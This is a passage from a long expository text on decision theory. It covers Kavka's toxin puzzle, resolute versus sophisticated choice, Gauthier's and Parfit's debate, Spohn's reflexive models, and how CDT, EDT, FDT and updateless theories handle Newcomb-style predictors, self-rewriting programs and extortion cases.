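She would most like to intend to drink and then not drink, but she cannot plan that. If she means to change her mind after midnight, then at midnight she doesn't intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend. She can plan for only two outcomes, $990,000 or nothing, and she would gladly accept a day of illness to get the larger one.

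Kavka thinks she still cannot get it, or only with extreme difficulty. On his account, intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, which are features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. The prize gives her a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so she cannot form the intention at will, just as she could not believe something because somebody paid her to. Rudy-Hiller (2019) points out in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers have since disagreed about which constraint on intentions stops her.

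The scanner need not be perfect. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70 to 80%. If the scanner is right 70% of the time, whether or not the agent intends to drink, an agent who intends to drink and does so expects $690,000, while one who only pretends to intend it expects $300,000. The calculation resembles the hitchhiker's, but the driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do, whereas the scanner detects only what the agent intends. Someone who sincerely intended to drink and then unexpectedly changed her mind would keep the whole million, which makes the toxin puzzle a harder test for any theory on which agents should follow through.

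### Sophisticated and resolute choice

A *sophisticated* chooser plans only for what she predicts she will choose, as Strotz's consistent planner does. She starts from the last decision and works backwards. Tomorrow afternoon, drinking will cost her $10,000 whether or not the million is in her account, so she will not drink. She therefore rules out every plan that includes drinking. She also rules out the intention to drink, since she cannot intend what she is sure she won't do, and so she gets nothing. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, notes that Kavka's argument amounts to the claim that the agent cannot help being sophisticated. A myopic agent, who thought only about her present wish for the money, would not rule out the intention.

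A sophisticated chooser evaluates single acts by what will follow from them and uses plans only as forecasts. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen proposed an alternative, *resolute* choice, in which the agent evaluates whole plans at the outset. The plan "intend to drink, then drink" is worth $990,000 and her only other plan is worth nothing, so a resolute chooser adopts the first. The next afternoon she drinks because that was the plan, although nothing forces her to and she would now be better off not drinking. McClennen treats the case as a problem of coordination within one person.

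Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, quotes McClennen's description of his own book as a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". Greene points out that resolute choice retains maximising but drops the assumption that an agent must always choose what is best from the standpoint of the present.

### Gauthier on dispositions and procedures

David Gauthier defended a similar view over two decades, but changed his mind about what to evaluate. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he evaluated dispositions. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements that benefit everyone involved, even when she could gain by breaking them. Other people can partly see her disposition, so they let her into profitable agreements but exclude an agent who breaks her word whenever she would gain by it. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) summarises the theory as the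 view that a disposition is rational if having it is expected to be best for the agent, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. A disposition to carry out intentions like the one in the puzzle would earn the agent $1,000,000 at a cost of $10,000, so drinking would be rational on this theory.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, instead evaluates procedures for deliberating. In his main example, adapted from Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The first farmer wants help now and can get it only by sincerely assuring the second that she will help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell up and move to Florida, so she will gain nothing by returning the help once she has had it. If she always decides by looking at future consequences, she knows she won't return it, so she cannot give the assurance and harvests alone.

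Gauthier concludes that a procedure for making decisions is rational if and only if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting the acts it makes possible as well as those it selects. An agent who will decide tomorrow only by tomorrow's consequences cannot sincerely intend tonight to drink, so deciding this way costs her $990,000.

He then looks for a better procedure. He calls an act *intentionally compatible* with earlier acts if the agent could have performed the earlier ones while consciously intending this one. Not flying is compatible with having bought a plane ticket, but refusing to help is incompatible with having sincerely promised help. A rule of always choosing compatible acts would be too strict, because someone who had foolishly promised to meet a friend no matter what would have to turn up even if she needed the time to prepare for an important interview. If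 the rule covered only commitments that had been rational to make, it would be too lax. A buyer who had offered $100 for something she could have had for $50 could then refuse to pay, and no seller who knew this would trust her offers.

Gauthier settles on a comparison of two expectations: how well the agent's life will go if she does the best act compatible with her commitment, and how well it would have gone had she made no commitment of that kind. If the first is at least as good as the second, she keeps the commitment. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she does whatever is now best. MacIntosh (2022) lists among Gauthier's principles that a rational agent does not carry out an intention when she expects to end up worse off than she would have been without it. In the toxin puzzle, the first expectation is $990,000 and the second is nothing, so she drinks the toxin.

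Gauthier answers people who find this mad by comparing it with binding. Suppose the donor would also pay the agent if she spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree that this was worth doing for a million dollars. But making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the night on the couch.

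### Whether the best plan makes the act rational

The couch shows that it would be rational to make up one's mind to drink if one could. Someone may accept that and still think drinking is irrational, so defenders of drinking need what Levy calls the Rational Action Principle: if it is rational to intend an act in circumstances one foresees, and those circumstances arise, then it is rational to perform the act, whatever one prefers by then. Ordinarily an intention is rational because the intended act is, but here the act would have to be rational because the intention is.

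One objection is that a third course, intending to drink and then changing one's mind, is better than the other two. Gauthier replies that nobody can choose this course, because anyone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. That is a good reply to someone who proposes the third course at midnight, but a weaker one to someone who first thinks of it the next afternoon, when the money is in the bank and changing her mind takes no planning.

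Levy therefore objects instead that ranking courses of action does not rank the acts within them. Intending and drinking is $990,000 better than doing neither, but not drinking is $10,000 better than drinking. Gauthier judges the course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course, so Levy argues that, by parity, he should judge the drinking by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking. Gauthier would deny the parity, since his theory has no separate standard for acts and counts an act as rational only if a rational procedure selects it. Levy replies that this is what Gauthier has to prove. The objection leaves Gauthier's inference unsupported but does not show that it is false.

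Parfit tries to show that the disposition theory is false by describing cases in which an advantageous disposition leads to terrible acts. In one, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier objects that such acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts would then achieve nothing, but it would still be rational on the disposition theory.

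In another case, two people are on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second person makes herself disposed to ignore threats. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that she should refuse and die. He later held that she should refuse only if she still has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition has made her life go better. Parfit answers that the disposition may have saved her life years ago, in which case Gauthier's theory still implies that she should refuse and die.

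Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of acting. The agent could then give up the coconut, but the theory would no longer require people to keep promises that they could break secretly and at a profit. It also would not require the agent to drink the toxin, because by the afternoon her disposition has already earned her the million and can now only make her ill.

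Parfit evaluates the disposition and the act separately, and concludes that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to do something and still irrational to do it. The disposition benefits the agent, and the act is an unwelcome side effect. This fits Kavka's toxin puzzle well, since the agent is paid for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not she drinks it. On Parfit's view, she should make herself disposed to drink if she can, though drinking will still be irrational. But he suggests drugs and hypnosis as ways of acquiring such dispositions, and Kavka's contract forbids such tricks. Without them she might have to convince herself that drinking is rational, and Parfit notes that it is hard to acquire a belief when one's only ground for it is that it would be useful.

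Gauthier thinks it is a mistake to accept an account of rational deliberation that makes it defeat its own aim when another account is available. Parfit doesn't think this defeat is a fault in the theory, because rewarding bad reasoning about facts would not make the reasoning good. Gauthier agrees about beliefs, which are true or false whether or not holding them is rewarded. Their most basic disagreement is about acts, which Gauthier thinks have no comparable standard apart from the agent's aim.

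Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and did not take account of Gauthier's latest work. The example of the burned manuscripts is a weaker objection to the later theory, because a man driven mad by a drug is not following a deliberative procedure. The point about side effects still applies to that theory, since the person who drinks the toxin is sane.

### Settled plans and resoluteness

Michael Bratman's theory of intention suggests a different defence of following through. Because people have limited time and reasoning power, they settle some questions in advance. Verbeek (2007) explains in *Rational Self-Commitment* that, on this theory, a plan makes conflicting options inadmissible. Someone who has decided to attend a conference no longer considers going to a faculty meeting on the same day, although she could go. Plans also resist reconsideration unless new information turns up. On this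 view, one evaluates the plan and the practice of leaving settled questions closed. An agent who follows this practice does not weigh drinking against not drinking in the afternoon, so it is no criticism of her that not drinking would come out better.

How far this applies depends on why the agent should not reconsider her plan. Verbeek describes a commuter called Ulysses who plans to go straight home past a bar called the Sirens. He knows he will want to join his friends when they call to him, and he has reason to decide beforehand because he distrusts the judgement he will make at the door. An eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but expects to feel differently at sixteen has no such reason to plan a life without them, because what is good for him will really have changed.

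The toxin drinker's position differs from the commuter's. Tomorrow she will correctly judge that drinking would make her ill and gain her nothing. She already thinks so tonight, and she has all morning to check. She therefore has no reason to avoid reconsidering out of distrust of her later judgement. Bratman does not seem to think that his theory justifies drinking. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the puzzle, and Levy describes Bratman as apparently sympathetic to Kavka's argument.

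In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even if one believes it conflicts with one's present preferences. She treats preferences as comparative evaluations, which people do not always act on, so choosing the option one ranks lower is not contradictory. One of her examples is a person who can retire comfortably only if she often saves small amounts while young. On each payday she would rather leave the saving to her future selves, since one contribution makes almost no difference, but she prefers saving every time to never saving. Andreou argues that if the saver can rationally be resolute, paying for a device that forces her to save is needlessly roundabout. Resoluteness is easier to defend here than in the toxin puzzle, because the saver's acts together produce her pension, whereas drinking the toxin produces only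 illness.

Andreou also questions the contrast between judging acts and judging procedures. What someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment, so one can evaluate both acts and procedures as wholes, or both as they unfold through time. She suggests that the two will conflict only if one mixes these methods. In the toxin case, evaluating both as wholes favours the course of action and the drinking, because drinking is the last part of a course that earned $990,000. Evaluating both as they unfold rejects drinking in the afternoon, along with any procedure that still recommends it by then. Parfit's combination of a rational disposition and an irrational act would come from judging the disposition over its whole life and the act by itself. He could accept much of this, since he thinks people should try to lose a disposition once it becomes harmful. But consistency alone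 does not tell the agent which method to use, and the agent needs to know that before deciding whether to drink.

### What a formal theory has to change

Let *h* be the agent's situation at some time, including everything that has happened so far, and let *A*(*h*) be the set of acts open to her. An agent who maximises expected utility at each moment chooses

$$\text{an act } a \text{ in } A(h) \text{ that maximises } E[u \mid h, a].$$

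CDT and EDT agree about what the agent should do in the afternoon, because she already knows whether she has been paid. Let π be the plan that was best at the outset. A resolute agent chooses π(*h*), the act that π prescribes in *h*. Once the agent has the million, maximising *u* over *A*(*h*) requires her not to drink, which leaves her with $1,000,000, and resolute choice requires her to drink, which leaves her with $990,000. No agent can do both, so a theory of resolute choice must change *u*, *A*(*h*) or the rule of maximising.

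One model changes the agent's preferences so that she loses *c* units of utility whenever she departs from a plan. If *c* is 15,000, not drinking is worth 985,000 and drinking 990,000, so a maximiser drinks. Kavka accepts that a promise to oneself could help someone who takes pride in never breaking such promises, but he stipulates that the agent is not like that. The change also works only for plans whose last step lowers her utility by less than *c*. And if *c* does not stand for anything she feels, subtracting it from her utilities is just a way of writing down a different rule of choice.

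*Changing the options.* One could say that after a genuine decision *A*(*h*) contains only π(*h*). Verbeek attributes this view to Scott Shapiro, for whom deciding makes the alternative unavailable. Drinking is then trivially rational, because it is her only option. Verbeek objects that on this view nobody could make a genuine decision and fail to carry it out, so deciding would be enough to cure weakness of will. The view also explains why she cannot refuse to drink, but the question was why she should not refuse. In effect, it turns every decision into a binding act that requires no sacrifice.

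*Changing the rule.* The remaining possibility is to leave her utilities and options alone and give up maximising at each moment. McClennen's agent always chooses π(*h*), and Bratman's does so unless new information reopens the question. Gauthier's rule needs two more quantities. Let *C*(*h*) be the acts in *A*(*h*) that are intentionally compatible with her past, and let *E*₀ be what she would have expected had she made no commitment. She chooses the best act in *C*(*h*) if

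$$\max_{a \in C(h)} E[u \mid h, a] \;\ge\; E_0,$$

and the best act in *A*(*h*) otherwise.

Gauthier's rule and McClennen's differ when a plan is a gamble. Gauthier gives a version of the harvest in which a farmer gets 5 if she works alone. If her neighbour helps and she helps in return, she gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and she learns which before her turn to help. If she takes the help and doesn't return it, she gets 10. The neighbour gets 9 without any exchange, 10 if she returns his help and 0 if she doesn't.

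A promise to help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, to the farmer. But if she is unlucky, keeping it leaves her with 0, less than the 5 she would have had without promising, so under Gauthier's rule she should break it. The neighbour can work this out, so he would expect 0.8 × 10, or 8, from helping her, and he prefers his 9.

| Rule | Toxin | Risky harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise at each moment | $0 | 5 |
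| Gauthier's two expectations | $990,000 | 5 |
| Always keep the plan that was best at the outset | $990,000 | 6.4 |

Gauthier once defended the last rule. He gave it up because an agent who carries out a failed threat, or keeps a promise that has turned out badly, disregards what she has since learned about whether the commitment served her aim. He recovers part of what he gave up by letting agents commit to general policies. If the farmer faced the risky harvest ten times, she could expect to gain 3 on eight occasions and lose 5 on two, for a total gain of 14. Keeping her word after one bad harvest would still leave her better off than if she had never adopted the policy.

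Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring disaster on the person who made it. No policy can make it rational to carry out such a threat, because the harm to her would outweigh everything the policy had gained her. She therefore cannot sincerely make the threat, even if it would almost certainly work and is her best protection. An agent who always keeps the plan that was best at the outset can make it, and so can an agent who follows an updateless theory when the prior favours the threat. If the threat fails, either agent will carry it out, knowing that it will ruin her and can no longer deter anyone.

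## How a commitment reaches the agent who predicts it

A threat deters people only if they expect the agent to carry it out, and the hitchhiker's promise saves her only if the driver expects her to pay. A formal model therefore has to specify where these expectations come from. The predictor might respond to the act itself, to the agent's state of mind before she acts, or to the procedure that produces the act. These possibilities correspond to different causal graphs, and what a theory recommends can depend on which graph one uses.

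### What the predictor responds to

In the following graphs of Newcomb's problem, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
CDT'S USUAL GRAPH
  act -----------------------> money
  prediction ----------------> money

THE PREDICTOR RESPONDS TO THE ACT
  act -----------------------> money
  act --> prediction --------> money

THE PREDICTOR RESPONDS TO THE STATE OF MIND
  state of mind --> act ---------> money
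  state of mind --> prediction --> money

THE PREDICTOR RESPONDS TO THE PROCEDURE
  procedure --> act ---------> money
  procedure --> prediction --> money
```

In the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000. If the act did influence the prediction, even a follower of CDT would take one box. But the prediction comes before the act, and the problem rules out backward causation.

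The state-of-mind graph suits a scanner that detects intentions or a driver who reads faces. A state of mind begins at a particular time, so it can affect only later predictions. The procedure graph has the same shape but suits a predictor who knows how the agent reasons and works out what the agent will conclude. This predictor can forecast the choice before the agent has heard of the boxes.

CDT sets the act from outside, which removes any arrow leading into it. A follower of CDT who regards the act as what she is choosing will therefore take both boxes in the last two graphs as well. A causal theory can recommend one box only if it models her as choosing her state of mind or her procedure.

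### Spohn's reflexive decision models

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that followers of CDT should take one box because their choice occurs at the level of their state of mind. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 and still accepted CDT. But he had come to think it was self-pitying and wrong for two-boxers to excuse ending up poor by saying that the problem rewards irrationality.

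An ordinary decision model contains the agent's acts and the events that matter to her, but not her deliberation. Spohn's *reflexive* models add a variable called a decision node. Each of its values is a complete decision situation she might be in, consisting of her beliefs, her desires and the intention that results from them. The decision node causes the act, but it may have other effects, since people's intentions often show in their faces and gestures. Spohn says his whole argument depends on this possibility.

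If the agent in the toxin puzzle puts off deciding until the vial is in front of her, her decision affects only whether she drinks, so she should decide not to. If she decides before midnight, her decision affects both the scanner's reading and whether she drinks. With the earlier figures, deciding to drink is then worth $990,000 and deciding not to is worth nothing. All the arrows in this graph are causal and run forward in time, so even CDT recommends deciding to drink.

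Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the decision situation causing both the act and the prediction. Ellery Eells had already put the agent's intention into the graph, but he assumed that an unknown factor caused both the intention and the prediction. On Eells's graph, the agent should take both boxes, because once she knows her own intention, her act gives her no more evidence about the unknown factor or the prediction.

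A variation on the smoking lesion shows why the position of the intention matters. Suppose the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. Eells's graph resembles the original lesion case, and Spohn's resembles the variation.

Spohn must also explain how an ordinary model, without the decision node, could give the same advice, since he thinks that both models represent the same decision. When one removes a common cause from a causal graph, its effects remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Normally this arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one. In the toxin puzzle, the steps would be:

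1. The full graph has arrows from the decision to the scanner's reading and from the decision to the drinking.
2. Removing the decision leaves an arrow from the reading to the drinking, because the scan comes first.
3. CDT deletes all arrows into acts, because it treats acts as under the agent's direct control. The reading and the drinking are now unconnected, and she should not drink.

Spohn changes the second step. In his version, the new arrow always runs from the act to the other effect, even if that effect came first, so it remains after the third step and drinking is the recommended act in the smaller graph. The arrow means only that the drinking and last night's scan result from the same decision, not that the drinking influences the scan. He points out that if the scan came after the drinking, the normal rule would produce an arrow from the drinking to the reading, and CDT would keep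 it. He thinks the timing of the scan is irrelevant to the causal structure, so it should not affect the advice.

This is persuasive if the agent makes her choice at the decision node. Someone who thinks she is still choosing when she picks up the vial will want to keep the normal rule, because by then she can no longer affect the reading. The change to the second step depends on Spohn's view of when she chooses, so it cannot independently support that view.

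### Whether the agent can decide early enough

Commitment is part of Spohn's definition of a decision. Each act in his graphs has exactly one decision node, and being decided includes refusing to reconsider. He discusses a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later decides not to. An observer may say that she made two real decisions about the same act, but Spohn's graphs represent the agent's own view, and she has not yet decided if she foresees deciding again.

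One can object that this presupposes an ability to commit, which the toxin puzzle puts in doubt. Someone who decides tonight to wash the dishes tomorrow often finds tomorrow that she still has to decide whether to do it. Her earlier decision is then only one thing to consider, like advice from a friend. The agent with the vial in her hand seems to be in the same position, but Spohn's graph has no node for the choice she makes at that point.

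A reply is that a program with this ability is easy to write:

```
To decide what to do in situation s:
    if the memory holds an entry for s, do what the entry says
    otherwise, do what CDT recommends in s
```

If the program stores the entry "drink" before midnight, a scanner reading its memory can find the entry, and the program will drink the next day. People do something similar when they carry out a plan even though they no longer feel like it.

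The reply shows that commitment is possible, but not that obeying the entry is rational when the time comes, which is what Kavka and Gauthier disagreed about. If the program cannot erase the entry, storing it is a binding act. If the program can erase it, someone still has to explain why it should not.

The program must also store its decision in time. Suppose the predictor examines the program before it learns about Newcomb's problem. She finds no entry for this situation, so unless she foresees that the program will add one, she predicts that it will follow CDT and probably leaves the box empty. Storing "take one box" afterwards does not change the box's contents.

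Spohn's agent faces the same difficulty, because in the usual story she first hears of the boxes after the predictor has left. He suggests that being rational had committed her to one-boxing all along, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. In the same way, people already believe, before anyone asks, that there are no polar bears in Africa. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, although he thinks his account of the toxin puzzle avoids it. The suggestion is also close to circular, because being rational could have committed her to one-boxing only if one-boxing is rational. A two-boxer would say it had committed her to two-boxing.

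Spohn leaves open what rule an agent should follow when a model contains several decision nodes. He sketches a procedure that works backwards from the last node, as a sophisticated chooser does. But it also lets a single decision settle several later acts, which is an element of resolute choice. His models of the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem have only one decision node each, so they don't depend on which rule is right.

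### Decision rules as variables

One can add the procedure to the graph instead of a state of mind. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* does this by giving each ordinary variable an extra parent called its mechanism, which sets the probabilities of the variable's values given its other causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's *decision rule*, which is the same as her policy if she faces only one decision. The mechanism of the prediction is the predictor's way of forecasting, which depends on the decision rule.

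The graph is most useful for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees whether box B is full before she chooses:

```
decision rule --> way of forecasting --> prediction --> money
decision rule --> act --------------------------------> money
prediction -----> act       (she sees whether box B is full)
```

If the predictor responded to the act here, the graph would contain a loop, because the prediction also affects the act. The predictor's 99% accuracy could also be impossible. Suppose she fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take one box, and the agent takes one box if and only if box B is empty. Every forecast will then be wrong. Meacham avoids this by forbidding such policies. In mechanised graphs the predictor responds to the agent's decision rule instead of the act. She forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and that question has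 an answer whether or not the box turns out to be full.

The agent has four possible decision rules. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, their expected values are as follows.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
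| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whatever they see, so without a commitment they expect only $11,000. If they can bind themselves before the forecast to take one box when the million is visible, they expect $990,010. They gain as much from binding themselves as the hitchhiker did. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, since she takes one box when she cannot see into box B.

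Mechanised graphs also let us classify decision theories by their calculations. A theory can condition on or intervene on either the act or the decision rule. Theories that choose an act also take into account what the agent has observed, and are called "updateful", as opposed to updateless.

Interventions can also follow physical or logical dependence. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which uses logical dependence, an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The last column of the table concerns a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program.

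| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act and the observation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act, condition on the observation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, but with logical dependence | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
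| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule, with logical dependence | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT differ only in the twin dilemma. Updateless CDT uses a physical graph, in which the shared source code causes each copy's decision rule separately. Changing one copy's rule does not change the other's, so defecting is still better. FDT uses a logical graph, in which the intervention changes what the source code does wherever it runs, so both copies change together and cooperating earns 2 instead of 1. Choosing a whole rule is enough to solve the problem with the visible million, but the twin dilemma also requires the logical graph.

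### What a self-rewriting agent protects itself against

A follower of CDT who can rewrite her own procedure will make herself cooperative before someone copies her, but not afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein conclude from this that, in general, CDT at time *t* recommends adopting a procedure that will always do whatever would have been best, judged by causal effects from *t* onwards. This procedure, often called "son of CDT", does well against predictors who learn about the agent after *t*, because the rewriting helps cause their predictions. It does no better than CDT against predictors whose information is older.

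Suppose a program rewrites itself on Monday and faces Newcomb's problem on Wednesday with a 99% accurate predictor. If the predictor is going to copy the program's code on Tuesday, a change on Monday will affect the copy. The program can therefore raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000 by rewriting itself to take only one box in this case. If the predictor copied the code on Sunday, nothing the program does on Monday can alter the copy, so the rewritten program takes both boxes, as CDT would, and can expect only $11,000.

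Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which this weakness exposes an agent to extortion. A researcher who can predict programs from their source code has written a virus that would attack the markets in which a wealthy trading program invests. If she releases it, she and the program will each lose $150 million unless the program pays her $100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she is confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the program can rewrite itself before she gets its code, CDT recommends becoming a program that refuses to pay. She then predicts the refusal and does not release the virus.

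In the *Retro Blackmail* problem, the researcher already has the program's original code, but the program can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this and uses the original code to predict whether it will. CDT treats her prediction as causally independent of the program's choice. If she has predicted that the program will rewrite itself to refuse, she won't release the virus whatever it does now. If she has predicted that it won't, she will release the virus, and refusing will cost the program $50 million more than paying. By this reasoning, rewriting itself can only hurt the program, so it leaves its code unchanged. The researcher predicts this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the program were certain that she had predicted no change, CDT would recommend paying up to $49 million to stop someone else from making the change.

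Updateless CDT does no better in this case, because the researcher's copy is not a physical effect of the program's decision rule. The researcher would not have released the virus against a program whose original code led it to rewrite itself. A defender of CDT can still say that CDT's reasoning contains no mistake, since rewriting the program does not alter the old code or anything the researcher computes from it.

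### Intervening on the output of a procedure

FDT deals with Retro Blackmail by denying that the program can hold the researcher's prediction fixed while it considers different choices. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and one gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. The calculators' colours are not linked in this way, even if both happen to be pink, because buying a green one in place of the first would not have changed the colour of the second.

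The difference from CDT is visible in the formulas. Let *P* be the agent's credences, *G* a graph of what depends on what, *x* her observations and *V* her utility. CDT and FDT choose the act *a* that maximises, respectively,

$$E[V \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{act}=a),\, x] \quad\text{and}\quad E[V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)].$$

In the second formula, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in the agent's model that represents what her procedure returns for these inputs. The model therefore refers to the procedure that is using it. This circularity is harmless, because she can have a variable for the answer without knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

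A follower of CDT uses the observation *x* to revise her credences, whereas a follower of FDT uses it to identify which output to intervene on. When the follower of FDT sees that box B is full, she asks what would happen if her procedure returned "take one box" given that observation. The predictor has been working out the same output, so if she would take both boxes on seeing B empty, returning "take one box" is worth $990,010 and returning "take both" is worth $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, by contrast, the lesion does not compute her procedure, so her chance of cancer is the same for either output and she smokes.

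This also separates FDT from EDT, as another extortion case from Soares and Fallenstein shows. An investing program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether the scandal has happened predicts whether the program would pay her $100 million if it received a letter from her. She sends the letter if there is no scandal and she predicts the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts it would refuse. The letter explains all this.

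EDT recommends paying, because once the letter has arrived, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. FDT treats the letter, but not the scandal, as depending on the program's procedure, so paying achieves nothing. The expected loss, including both the scandal and the payment, is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million, for a program that would pay, compared with 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million, for one that would refuse.

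### What if a fixed procedure returned something else?

FDT requires the agent to suppose something impossible. If her procedure returns "take one box" for given inputs, it does so as necessarily as 6,288 plus 1,048 equals 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, she must ask what would be true if the same procedure returned "take both boxes" for those inputs. Philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*.

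Some counterpossibles seem to have sensible answers. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the unproven claim that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. People can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP were true, and their description would still seem right if someone proved the claim false. But after such a proof, assuming P = NP would produce a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including both "encryption would fail" and "encryption would be safe".

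The agent might try to avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would not help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor forecast the output of her actual procedure. To make the prediction match the different procedure's output, she would again have to suppose that her actual procedure returns something it does not.

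One approach is to draw a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on its output. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the node to that act, works out the effects along the arrows and calculates the expected utility. FDT solves the examples above this way, but somebody supplied the graph in each of them.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why it is hard to construct such a graph from a description of the world. One would have to recognise the agent's algorithm in another machine, even if it were written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. The graph must also cover opponents who are not exact copies of the agent. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. To get these figures,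 the graph needs two arrows to the opponent's act, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of chance. It is harder still to say what changes when an opponent relies on a rough model of the agent, or runs an algorithm that merely tends to agree with hers.

According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, one can estimate what EDT needs by observing similar agents in the same situation. For CDT, one can randomly assign acts to those agents, provided that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment, and for updateless CDT one can randomly assign decision rules. But nobody has yet described, even in principle, an experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention, which FDT requires. The paper suggests updateless EDT as a probable substitute for FDT, since it needs only observations and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems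 that philosophers doubt are well defined.

*Proofs.* The other approach does without the graph. Soares and Fallenstein treat the world as a program *E* that contains the agent's program *A* and returns an outcome. They then search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome *o*, look for an act *a* such that "if *A* returns *a*, then *E* returns *o*" is provable.
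3. Return the first such act. If there is none for any outcome, return the first act on the list.

In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The search begins with losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome, since the researcher blackmails programs that pay, but it finds a proof that refusing does, because the researcher's calculation about *A* would also return "refuse". The search therefore returns "refuse". Nobody had to specify where in the world the copy was, because the proof accounts for its location.

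The method can fail badly when it is used to evaluate another program. Let *A* be a program that always refuses. Peano arithmetic proves that *A* does not pay, so it also proves "If *A* pays, then it loses nothing", because the first half is provably false. If the search checks paying before refusing, it returns "pay" as the best act available to *A*, although a program that paid would lose $100 million. The same error can arise for any act that a program provably does not perform. This is a particular problem for a theory of precommitment, because a program that has irrevocably bound itself provably does not perform the acts it has ruled out.

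The error does not arise when *A* is the search procedure. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that *A* does not return some act *a*. Then it would also prove that returning *a* leads to the best outcome on the list. The search would find this proof and return either *a* or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. Returning *a* would contradict the original proof, so if arithmetic is consistent, *A* returns the other act and does get the best outcome. If arithmetic does not rule out any act in this way, the proofs the search finds describe real consequences.

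Even then, the procedure only defines the best act. No computer could run it, since it requires settling whether a proof exists, and it can recommend an act on its merits only if some outcome of that act is provable. It therefore cannot handle a predictor who is right with probability 99%. For that, the agent would need the probability of each outcome given that *A* returns *a*. If *A* certainly does not return *a*, that condition has probability zero, and the conditional probability is undefined on the usual definition. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not yet worked out, might help, but they knew of no satisfactory one.

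## From which point in time a commitment should be judged

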